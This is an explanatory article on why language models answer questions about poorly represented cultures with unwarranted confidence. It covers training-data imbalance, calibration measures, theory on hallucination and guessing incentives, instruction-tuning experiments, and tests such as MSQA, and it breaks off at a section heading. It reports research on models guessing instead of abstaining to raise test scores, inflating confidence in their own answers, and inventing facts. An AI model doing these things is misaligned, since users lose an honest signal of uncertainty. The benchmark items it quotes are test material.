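# Overconfidence in language models about cultures and regions they represent poorly

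## What it means to be overconfident about a place or a people

A large language model is a program trained on a vast number of documents to write text by predicting what comes next. Chatbots built on these models answer questions about almost any country, language or community. They are wrong more often about the ones that the documents cover poorly, a pattern that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) traces to the mostly Western origin of training data. Yet they answer in much the same assured tone. Researchers call a model overconfident when its confidence exceeds the share of its answers that are right.

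A traveller in Iran might ask a chatbot how to reply when a taxi driver says, at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." Iranians would recognise the offer as taarof, a system of ritual politeness in which people often make offers as a formality, and the passenger should insist on paying. A chatbot might instead give a fluent answer that advises the traveller to thank the driver warmly and accept. In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) wrote 450 role-play scenes about taarof, including this taxi ride, and tested five models released in 2024 on them. One of the most common failures of Meta's Llama 3 was accepting an offer without first refusing it. Software that rates politeness rated most of Llama 3's replies as polite.

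The traveller sees one reply, but not how well the model answers other questions about Iranian manners, what probability it assigned to this answer, or what different advice it might have given a minute later. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MSQA*, a test of cultural knowledge in 11 languages, that users get individual answers and no accuracy table. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that models seldom say how sure they are unless someone asks. As a result, the advice about Tehran looks as reliable as advice about tipping in New York.

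### How training text comes to be uneven

A culture, region or language is poorly represented when a model's training data contains little text about it or little written by its own people. Many open training sets start from Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes monthly archives of web pages, and those archives are already uneven. By Common Crawl's own count, African country domains such as .ke and .ng supply 0.61% of its pages in 2026, up from 0.48% in 2019. South American domains supply 2.97% and European ones 29.70%. Another 45% of pages are on .com and .net addresses, which can't be assigned to a continent, so Africa's real share may be much higher.

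Counting by language avoids the .com problem. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) sets each language's share of Common Crawl pages beside its share of the world's speakers:

| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
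| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

These are all big languages. Vaughan (2025), an engineer at Common Crawl, writes that the software that labels its pages recognises 160 languages. Africa alone has more than two thousand, as Grimbly notes in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026). Common Crawl acknowledges that English is overrepresented and has invited speakers of other languages to send in web addresses.

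Engineers then filter the archive, which introduces further bias. C4 is a widely used English dataset that its makers cleaned with lists of banned sites and words. It leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and United States news, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), which adds that data for smaller languages is much noisier. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) reports that FineWeb2, a newer dataset covering languages other than English, holds 6.4 trillion bytes of Russian, 1.7 trillion of German, 130 billion of Hindi and 3.3 billion of Swahili. These figures overstate the amount of Hindi text relative to German, because Hindi script takes three bytes per character and most German letters take one. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) finds that all African languages together make up less than 0.5% of the dataset.

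Measuring the volume of text in a language also overstates how much of it comes from the language's speakers. Of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in *FineWeb2* (2025), 70% get more than half their documents from Bible or Wikipedia sites. A Bible translation can teach a model a language's grammar but almost nothing about how its speakers marry or settle debts.

In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used web addresses to sort 30.9 billion documents by region as well as language. They could assign a region to only about a quarter of the documents, and a web address is weak evidence of who wrote a page. They found some text for every combination of region and cultural topic they checked, but the amount varied more than a hundredfold between regions. British English had 1.33 billion documents and Chichewa from Malawi had 546. In the Caribbean, Oceania and Middle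 Africa, main languages other than English supplied at most 5% of the text, and English supplied most of the rest. Poorly represented regions therefore usually have a little text rather than none, and it often comes from very few sites. A third of the language-and-region pairs they studied closely drew over half their documents from a single site.

Later training adds little cultural content. After the first stage, developers train a model on example requests and replies to turn it from a text predictor into an assistant (instruction tuning), and often on worked solutions to hard problems (reasoning data). In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag cultural content in samples from public datasets of each type. It tagged 65% of the web text as cultural, 12% of the instruction data and under 1% of the reasoning data, which is nine-tenths mathematics.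 The 65% figure doesn't represent the web as a whole, because they sampled most languages equally, and human annotators agreed only loosely on what counts as cultural, but neither weakness could plausibly explain such a steep fall.

### Language, country and community

Studies often treat the language of a question as a proxy for the country it concerns, and the country as a proxy for everyone who lives there. Either proxy can be inaccurate, and a wrong answer has a different cause in each case.

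In the taarof scenes, the language of the question alone affected the replies. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues put the same scenes in Persian instead of English, the share of fitting replies from DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, so the model had some knowledge of the custom that English questions often failed to draw out. Deleting the words "in Iran" from the English version made little difference to the larger models. But *The Masked Advantage* (2026) finds that translating culture-specific questions into English generally works better, except in languages rich in data, such as Chinese and French, or where a model's developers come from the region. A wrong reply in Hausa about Nigerian law might reflect weak Hausa or thin knowledge of Nigeria, and a test that changes both the language and the country cannot separate the two causes. Many tests in African languages consist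 of exam questions translated from English, so they measure command of the language but reveal little about knowledge of Africa.

A language does not identify a country either. *AtlasNLP* (2026) observes that English is used worldwide, so it gives little evidence of which country a dataset represents. Only 18% of the datasets in the catalogue's core explicitly name a country. Al Ghussin and colleagues found that the mix of topics in Arabic web text from Egypt differs from that in Arabic web text from Morocco by about forty times what chance variation would produce. Their topic labels matched human judgement poorly, but the difference remained when they scrambled many of the labels.

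Models can also blur the differences between regions of a country. *Common to Whom?* (2026) asked models about customs in separate regions of India. The expected answer to a question about which colours to avoid in western India was black, during auspicious holidays. Models added new-moon days, mourning periods and particular weekdays, which obscured the regional custom with general remarks. *TALES* (2025), a study of stories written by language models, illustrates the same blurring with a line that credits the Kanjeevaram saree to Andhra Pradesh instead of neighbouring Tamil Nadu. A community can be poorly represented in web text even when its country, like India, is well represented.

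### How researchers measure confidence

A model gives off three signals that researchers treat as confidence.

Token probability is the probability a model assigns to its answer. Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and compute a probability for each possible next token before choosing one. On multiple-choice questions, Grimbly rescales the probabilities of the answer letters to add up to one. Users normally do not see these numbers, and researchers can use them only where the developer gives access.

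Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in its reply, as a number or in words such as "certainly" or "I think". Anyone can ask for it, but it is itself generated text, and asking for a confidence figure can change the model's answer.

Agreement across samples relies on models choosing their words partly at random. Grimbly draws ten answers to the same question and takes the share that match the most common one. Seven matching answers give a score of 0.7, and ten give 1.0, even if they are all wrong.

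Whichever signal they use, researchers can then ask whether it matches reality. A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. The researcher sorts *n* answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

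ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

An ECE of zero is a perfect score. ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, so an underconfident model and an overconfident one can have the same ECE, and a claim of overconfidence also needs the signed difference. Chen and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and Grimbly uses fifteen with equal numbers of answers, which makes their figures hard to compare directly.

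Ranking quality (AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Subtracting ten points from every confidence score would change a model's calibration but not its ranking quality. Ranking quality determines how useful it can be for a model to abstain, which means declining to answer or saying it doesn't know. A model that abstains on the questions it is least sure of will withhold mostly wrong answers if its ranking is good, but right and wrong answers alike if its ranking is at chance. The fraction of questions it still answers is called the answered share.

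### Why an average can hide the problem

Suppose a model states 85% confidence on each of 1,000 questions, of which 900 concern a well-represented region and 100 a thinly represented one.

| Region | Questions | Right | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well represented | 900 | 810 | 90% | 85% | −5 points |
| Thinly represented | 100 | 40 | 40% | 85% | +45 points |
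| Both together | 1,000 | 850 | 85% | 85% | 0 |

If a model answers 900 questions about one region with 90% accuracy and 100 about another with 40% accuracy, all at 85% confidence, its pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. All the answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 85%. The model is underconfident by 5 points about the first region and overconfident by 45 points about the second, but these errors cancel because 900 × 5 equals 100 × 45. AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, would be 0.5, the chance level, because every answer has the same confidence. That would be a sign of a problem, but it would not identify which region's users get the overconfident answers.

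Real models vary their confidence, and the gaps rarely cancel this exactly. But even without cancellation, a small group's miscalibration can have little effect on the pooled ECE. A group that makes up a fraction *w* of the test and has an ECE of *g*, measured in the same bins, can add at most *w* × *g* to the pooled figure. If the thinly represented region supplied 1% of the questions, its 45-point gap could add at most 0.45 points.

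Researchers can therefore detect overconfidence about a group only by breaking results down by group. A stricter standard, called multicalibration, requires confidence to match accuracy within every group on a list. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) motivates it with the example of a score that is overconfident about academic citations, underconfident about state capitals and perfectly calibrated overall. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) makes the same argument about groups of people. The groups may overlap, so a question in Hausa about a wedding in Kano can belong to a language, a country and a community at once. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), the promise to users is that they can take the score at face value, on average, in every listed group.

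The guarantee doesn't cover groups missing from the list, and many are missing. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reports that existing evaluations cover two of Oceania's more than 1,400 languages. In *AtlasNLP*, 39 of 197 countries have no dataset that explicitly represents them. Nobody can yet say how large the gap is for these places.

### Ignorance and stereotyping

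A model can know very little about a place without being overconfident about it. Grimbly gives the case of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is close to zero, and a user who sees the 30% figure knows to check elsewhere. But its ranking quality is at chance, so the figure doesn't help the user pick out the correct answers. A model can also be overconfident on a subject it knows well, for example if it is right 90% of the time but claims 99% confidence.

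Stereotyping differs from overconfidence because the fault lies in what an answer assumes about people. Sahu and colleagues tag culture as knowledge separately from culture as bias. They illustrate bias with a test question in which Tanisha Jackson and Jenny Huynh both arrive at a courthouse and the model must say who abstains from drugs. Nothing in the text indicates which woman does, so choosing either one means relying on what her name suggests. That would be objectionable at any level of confidence. A model can also be overconfident without stereotyping anyone, for example by confidently giving the wrong date for a festival.

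Overgeneralising is closer to the taxi example. *ScopeBench* (2026) distinguishes presenting a local norm as universal from assigning it to the wrong country. Both are errors of content, and a model can make either one hesitantly. They become overconfidence when the model's certainty in such answers exceeds the rate at which they are right. A shortage of training text largely explains the mistakes, but it does not by itself explain the lack of hesitation, since a model trained on little text about Malawi could in principle hedge or decline to answer.

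## Theory and training experiments on why the tone stays assured

Mathematical work explains why a model makes more mistakes about rarely documented facts, and why common tests reward guessing. Experiments on real models address tone more directly, showing that instruction tuning raises confidence even in languages absent from the tuning data. None of this work compares answers about well-documented regions with answers about thinly represented ones, so an explanation of the assured tone has to combine these separate findings.

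### Why rare facts produce errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether a statement is valid, because a model that could do the first could also be used to do the second. Statisticians have studied for decades why such judgments go wrong, and the same reasons also apply to writing. The argument concerns base models, which have completed the first stage of training but not instruction tuning, and it generously assumes that the training text contains no errors.

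Every plausible statement belongs either to a set V of valid statements or to a set E of errors. In an imagined exam, half the statements come from the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can be used to judge these statements by accepting each one to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejecting the rest.

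The judge can fail in two ways. When it accepts an error, the model must write that error with a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the exam, so mistakes of this kind are at least twice as common in the model's writing as in the exam. The judge can also reject valid statements. Suppose the rejected ones make up 10% of the training text. A calibrated model then draws about 10% of its own output from statements that it would reject. Each of those has a tiny probability, so the valid ones among them can fill only a small part of the 10%, and errors fill the rest. Together the two cases give

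error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of judging mistakes) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The term δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training text. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, because it applies at one threshold instead of at every level of confidence. The first stage of training tends to keep δ small. If δ were large, rescaling those probabilities would improve the model's predictions, and training would normally have made that improvement already.

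Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from other words, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. For patternless facts like this, Kalai and colleagues borrow a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher logs 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the log, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, the share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else estimates how often a question will concern a fact that the training text never gave. Call that share *s*. With *N* training examples, and with at least 99% probability,

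error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question. The rule of thumb is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum, with an error rate of at most about s + 13/√N.

The table shows the results of both formulas for two invented regions, each with a million training examples about dates, assuming a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0).

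| Invented region | Facts seen once (s) | Guaranteed minimum error rate | Error rate a calibrated model can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well represented | 5% | none | 6% |
| Thinly represented | 40% | 28% | 41% |

No calibrated base model could bring errors about the second region down to the 6% that is possible for the first. But with 10,000 examples instead of a million, the correction term grows to 0.90 and the formula no longer guarantees a minimum error rate for either region. The theorem is therefore least informative about places with the least text, although Turing's reasoning still suggests many errors there.

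Models plausibly make errors about local matters because many local facts are long-tail knowledge, which appears very rarely in training text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later *Nature* version of this work, gives obituaries and town meeting notes as places where facts appear once. It contrasts these facts with country capitals, which appear repeatedly and which models rarely get wrong. The theorem is limited in what it can explain about culture. It assumes that people ask about facts in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, but residents of a small town may ask mostly about things that text seldom covers. It also concerns facts with no pattern, whereas taarof follows one. Wrong advice about the taxi fare seems to come more from applying another culture's pattern than from lacking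 an isolated fact such as a date.

Models can also invent facts when the true ones aren't rare. For example, they have often made up references, even though the titles of academic papers usually appear in several places online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store such titles. Models could therefore give wrong answers about a region even when the facts about it are repeated often.

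### Why tests reward guessing

The lower bound applies to base models, and later training could in principle remove the errors by teaching a model to decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* disputes the common belief that invented answers are inevitable on these grounds. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to everything else would never invent an answer.

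Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests discourages language models from admitting uncertainty. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, and any guess that could be right scores better on average than abstaining.

If a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold *t*, the penalty for an error should be t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so the 30% guess is worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2 in one place, but its own formula and the *Nature* version both give 3.) The next table adds an answer with an 80% chance of being right, which might be about a better-documented place.

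| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score of a 30% guess | Average score of an 80% answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-nothing) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.75, the best policy is to answer the question about the well-documented place and decline the one about the thinly represented place. Under right-or-nothing marking, the best policy is to answer both. This is the closest the argument comes to explaining why answers about thinly represented places sound like all the others.

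Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined create this incentive by using right-or-nothing marking. In the *Nature* version, they also measured the effect of this marking on four models released in 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. They added a safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the safeguard cut correct answers from 49% to 42%. The scores with a one-point penalty for wrong answers imply that it also cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject it.

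A second part of that experiment suggests that marking isn't the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues told the models how many points they would lose for an error. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points all four still scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to decline every question. A model that guessed only to raise its score would have stopped once guessing lowered it, so these models also misjudged how likely they were to be right.

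Nobody in this work trained one model under each marking scheme and compared the results. Developers use test scores to choose data and methods, so it is reasonable to infer that scores shape models, but the experiment measures an incentive, not its effect on training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 paper he co-wrote, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical".

### Why an error need not sound assured

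The theory predicts that a model will make more errors on topics with little training data, but not that it will word those errors as firmly as its correct answers.

For a base model, the theory predicts low confidence in one sense. A calibrated model that has never seen someone's birthday should give each possible date a probability of about 1 in 365, so its token probabilities reflect its uncertainty. But the model still has to output something, and it presents whichever date it picks as a plain statement. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Someone who saw all three replies would know not to believe any of them, but a user normally sees only one.

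The marking argument also doesn't explain tone. It proves that abstaining never scores better than guessing when only right answers earn marks. But a multiple-choice test that records only the chosen letter gives "probably B" the same mark as "certainly B", so it rewards a model for answering but not for sounding certain.

Human preferences may be that reason. Developers often train assistants with a reward model, a second program that scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites work by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often give higher scores to high-confidence replies, whether or not they are correct. Training with such a reward model would raise confidence on every topic, so even without any regional bias, the harm would fall mainly where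 answers are often wrong.

Stated confidence seems to vary less than accuracy. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) gave five models 10,000 reasoning problems and asked how sure they were of their answers. Most stated confidence levels exceeded 90%, although accuracy differed considerably between models. This comparison is between models rather than topics, so it is only suggestive evidence about whether one model would be as confident about Malawi as about France.

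### Instruction tuning raises confidence across languages

Training experiments give more direct evidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of English multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The tuned versions were on average 3.7 percentage points more accurate, but their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.131 higher. In the worst case, Google's Gemma 3 4B, accuracy rose from 49% to 57% while ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.38.

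Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, asked whether this damage spreads to languages outside the tuning data. They tuned three small open models from 2023 and 2024 on public datasets in data-rich languages, so they could compare each model before and after the same tuning. They tested the models on GlobalMMLU, which has the same questions in 42 languages, and on MMLU-ProX, which covers 29 languages and offers up to ten answers per question. They measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen answer, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the options sum to one.

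The tuning data reportedly contained no Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and Benin. Tuning still raised confidence on Yoruba questions, while accuracy stayed about the same. Before tuning, two of the models answered about 27% of these questions correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

The size of the effect varied greatly. Averaged over the 42 languages of GlobalMMLU, ECE rose most for Gemma 2 2B tuned on the OpenHermes dataset, from 0.051 to 0.317, while that model's accuracy rose only from 32.6% to 37.2%. ECE rose least for Mistral 7B, from 0.041 to 0.053, after tuning on the same dataset, so the tuning data alone cannot explain the loss of calibration.

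Results for individual languages complicate the story further. The table shows the strongest case, Gemma 2 2B with OpenHermes.

| Language | Accuracy before tuning | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after tuning with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.1% | 52.9% | 0.032 | 0.311 | 0.045 |
| Hindi | 31.2% | 36.3% | 0.055 | 0.417 | 0.056 |
| Swahili | 32.3% | 35.6% | 0.045 | 0.311 | 0.044 |
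| Chichewa | 28.6% | 30.1% | 0.061 | 0.231 | 0.064 |
| Amharic | 26.8% | 28.1% | 0.071 | 0.187 | 0.083 |
| Average of 42 languages | 32.6% | 37.2% | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |

Tuning made calibration much worse in English too, and the ECE for Chichewa and Amharic ended up lower than for English because the model was less confident in those languages. The gap between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE, so average confidence in Chichewa was at most 30.1 + 23.1, or about 53%. If the English gap was all overconfidence, as the plots by Huang and colleagues suggest, average confidence in English was about 84%. The model's internal confidence fell in the thinly represented language, but not enough to match its accuracy. Hindi had the worst calibration in the table because confidence stayed high while accuracy was much lower than in English.

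Token probabilities in this experiment gave some indication that the model was weak in Chichewa, but users don't see token probabilities. If the written replies kept an even tone, that indication was lost between the probabilities and the wording. Huang and colleagues did not study the wording.

In some of the other results in their tables, tuning improved calibration. On MMLU-ProX, Mistral 7B's average ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.132 after tuning on OpenHermes, and to 0.129 with another dataset. Some models also gained considerable accuracy on that test. The claim that confidence rises with little or no gain in accuracy fits the GlobalMMLU results better.

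Both tests also use translated questions, so they provide evidence about thinly represented languages. The experiment did not test whether the findings apply to English questions about thinly represented places.

Huang and colleagues offer only a tentative explanation for why tuning in one set of languages affects another. Earlier studies found that tuning makes a model's internal representations of different inputs more alike, and theoretical work links that loss of variety to worse calibration on unfamiliar material.

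### Label smoothing

The same experiment tested label smoothing as a remedy. In ordinary tuning, the next token in the example has a target probability of 1 and every other token has a target of 0. With a smoothing rate β and K possible tokens, label smoothing lowers the first target to 1 − β + β/K and raises each of the others to β/K. At the usual rate of 0.1, training stops rewarding the model for becoming almost certain.

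Smoothing helped Gemma 2 2B the most, cutting its average ECE from 0.317 to 0.044, slightly below its level before tuning, while changing accuracy by only 0.2 points. In the weakest case, ECE fell from 0.053 to 0.043. Gemma 2 2B improved without any examples in Yoruba or Chichewa, which makes smoothing attractive for languages where good examples are scarce.

Smoothing worked less reliably with Alpaca, another tuning dataset, where it lowered the average ECE of Gemma 2 2B only from 0.242 to 0.170. For Mistral 7B in Amharic, it raised ECE from 0.144 to 0.204 at a rate of 0.1 and to 0.321 at 0.2. The higher rate also cut that model's English accuracy from 55% to 47%. Huang and colleagues conclude that smoothing improves calibration across all languages, which holds on average but not in every case they report.

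Huang and colleagues did not report how well the models' confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones. The smoothed model answered only 29% of Chichewa questions correctly, and its low ECE there doesn't show that its confidence could help users pick out the correct answers.

### Higher confidence in the model's own answers

Once a model has given an answer, the conversation can make it more confident. Chat systems wrap each exchange in a template that marks which words came from the user and which from the assistant. In experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, adding the template raised ECE by a further 0.027 on average, a small effect compared with that of tuning. The label on the answer had a much larger effect than the addition of the template.

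They showed a model a question with one possible answer, either as the assistant's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this for all four options of each question and collected confidence in three ways:

| How they collected confidence | Average rise when the answer appeared as the model's own, six open models | Rise for GPT-5.2 |
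|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Percentage stated by the model | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. Since exactly one option is correct, confidence in the four options should total 100%. The total was between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own. Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. The effect of ownership varied by model, and for Llama 3.1 70B the stated percentage rose by only 1.5 points.

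In this design the researchers assigned the model its "own" answers instead of letting it choose, and they used every option, including ones it would probably never have given. The requests also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so some of the gap may come from phrasing. Follow-up tests on mathematics, common misconceptions and questions without listed options also found rises, though smaller ones on average.

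These tests all used standard benchmarks and did not break down results by language or region. There is still reason to expect the bias to matter more on topics the model represents poorly, because confidence cannot go above 100% and answers that start near the top have little room to rise. The clearest increases were among wrong answers that got almost no confidence when they came from the user, but up to 60% when they appeared as the model's own. If answers about a poorly represented region more often start with low confidence, the bias would hide more of the model's doubt there, a prediction that would be simple to test.

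The finding also suggests an improvement that requires no retraining. Before asking the model for a confidence figure, a developer can present its answer as though the user had supplied it. This made the requested figure less overconfident but left the original reply as assured as before.

### Internal signals for known and unknown names

A model may have internal information about what it doesn't know that never appears in its reply. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looked for this information with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many features that each respond to something more specific. Some features indicated whether the model recognised a name, such as that of an athlete or a film, as one it could recall facts about.

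These features causally affect behaviour. Artificially strengthening them could make a model refuse questions about names it knew, or invent details about names it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The researchers found the features in a base model, but the same features also controlled refusals in the chat version, which suggests that tuning made use of an existing signal. This also weakens the idea that models give assured answers because they contain no internal signal of what they don't know.

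The study does not compare names from well-documented regions with names from thinly represented ones, so it cannot show whether the signal works equally well for a Malawian musician and an American one. The signal may also fail on questions about local customs. In the taxi example, the model has certainly seen the words "Iran" and "taxi" many times but may not have learned the custom that connects them, and a signal that responds to familiar names could wrongly indicate that it knows the answer. The model might then refuse questions that contain unfamiliar names but still answer questions about unfamiliar customs when the names are familiar. If so, models would be most misleading about places that are famous but poorly described.

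### Which links are proved, measured and inferred

Two mathematical results hold only under their stated assumptions. The first is that calibrated base models must make errors on facts that follow no pattern, in proportion to how many of those facts appear only once in the training data. The second is that grading that gives credit only for correct answers never favours abstaining. Applying the first result to real regions would require a count, for each region, of the facts that appear only once, which Kalai and colleagues do not provide.

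Researchers have measured a rise in confidence after instruction tuning. Huang and colleagues come closest to showing a cause, because they tuned the models themselves, but their evidence covers small, older models and translated multiple-choice questions. Ownership bias has also been measured, and it appeared in the more recent GPT-5.2, but only on general questions.

The link to tone is an inference in three steps: models get rare facts wrong, guess instead of refusing to answer, and word those guesses firmly. No single experiment has tested all three steps with questions about a poorly represented place. The last step has the weakest support because most of these studies measured probabilities or requested confidence figures and did not examine the wording of ordinary replies. The best-supported account is that training raises confidence broadly, while accuracy depends on how well the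 training text covered the subject. If so, a model can mislead people about poorly documented places without having a special bias towards them.

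## Tests of cultural knowledge with checkable answers

The most direct way to test for overconfidence is to ask a model questions with known answers and have it state how sure it is of each reply. Chen and colleagues did this with MSQA, their test of cultural knowledge in 11 languages. Most of the models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they claimed more than 90% confidence. This is weaker evidence about poorly represented cultures than it first appears, because the result pools all the languages and the question writers favoured items that models get wrong.

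### Writing and marking the questions

MSQA has 1,064 questions: 151 in English, 150 in Chinese, and 80 to 95 each in French, Indonesian, Korean, Japanese, Portuguese, Thai, Russian, Spanish and Malay. Native speakers looked for facts in local encyclopedias, official sites, dictionaries, news media and forums, and wrote each question in the language of its source. One Malay question asks how many times mourners strike the taliwi gong at the end of a funeral among the Murut Kolor, a people of Borneo. Every question has one short answer that was settled by the end of 2023. Chen and colleagues searched for direct evidence in English and found it for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions.

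Each of 21 models from 2025 and 2026 received every question five times. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the 21, judged whether each reply contained the reference answer. In a second pass, it sorted the failures into wrong answers and abstentions. Refusals, expressions of doubt and replies that gave only background counted as abstentions.

Gemini graded replies from several models, including its own, so its grading could be biased. Human annotators checked 600 of its grades and agreed with 98% of them, and agreement was about the same for Gemini's own replies as for those of two other models. The check included no Chinese or English replies, and it covered only whether an answer was right, not whether a failure was an error or an abstention.

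That second distinction is hard for an automatic judge to make. *KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 938 questions about Korea. Its judge at first agreed with human experts on only 75% of such cases. It had counted invented excuses, irrelevant answers and garbled text as abstentions. Clearer instructions raised agreement to 98%.

The MSQA answer key may also contain mistakes. An appendix gives 1916 as the year Brazil became a united kingdom with Portugal, which happened in 1815. The date could be a misprint in the appendix, but if the key is wrong too, a model that confidently answers 1815 looks overconfident.

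### Scores by model and language

The main MSQA score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions a model answers correctly and the percentage of attempted questions it answers correctly. If a model never abstains, the score equals its accuracy.

| Model | English | Portuguese | Chinese | Thai | Malay | Japanese | All 11 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.9 | 70.7 | 56.8 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 52.8 | 68.7 |
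| GPT-5.5 | 58.8 | 59.4 | 44.5 | 58.5 | 51.8 | 48.0 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.1 | 50.0 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 35.5 | 52.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.4 | 67.3 | 11.3 | 16.9 | 39.1 | 42.0 | 49.0 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro-H | 53.3 | 56.1 | 55.7 | 30.9 | 33.4 | 27.6 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-Next | 39.8 | 35.6 | 30.3 | 22.5 | 16.9 | 10.2 | 26.3 |
| Average of 21 models | 51.9 | 53.7 | 40.3 | 36.9 | 34.5 | 26.7 | 43.5 |

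Chen and colleagues interpret this spread as a "Locality Effect", in which models do best on cultures that their training data probably covered well. The average scores fit that idea poorly. Models scored lowest in Japanese, although Common Crawl holds nearly four times as many Japanese pages as the number of speakers would predict, and they scored higher in Portuguese than in English. Chen and colleagues also give a simpler explanation, which is that the Japanese set contains more questions about deep history and belief, while the Portuguese and Thai sets are easier. Because the question sets differ in difficulty and the languages differ in training text, the average scores cannot separate the two effects.

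Comparing models within one language avoids this problem because they all faced the same questions. Doubao 2.0 Pro-H, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, came ninth overall but second in Chinese. That is better evidence that training data matters. (Some of the researchers work at ByteDance, but its models did not do especially well overall.)

In 47% of wrong replies, the model named the wrong custom, belief or symbol, often a more famous one from the same region or topic. A reader who knew only the famous one would probably find such a reply plausible.

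### Confidence far above accuracy

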